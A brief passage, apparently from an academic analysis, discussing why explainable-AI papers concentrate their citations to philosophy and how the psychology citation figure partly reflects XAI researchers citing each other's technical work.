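The concentration of citations may depend as much on what XAI papers need from philosophy as on how they find it. A paper that spends one sentence on the idea that people ask contrastive questions needs only one reference, and authors tend to choose the one that others have used. XAI takes many separate experimental results from psychology, each with its own paper, which would spread the citations more widely. This seems plausible to me, but the comparison is imperfect because at least two of the ten works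 in Jacovi's psychology list are technical papers on attribution methods for neural networks. The low figure for psychology therefore partly reflects how XAI researchers cite each other.
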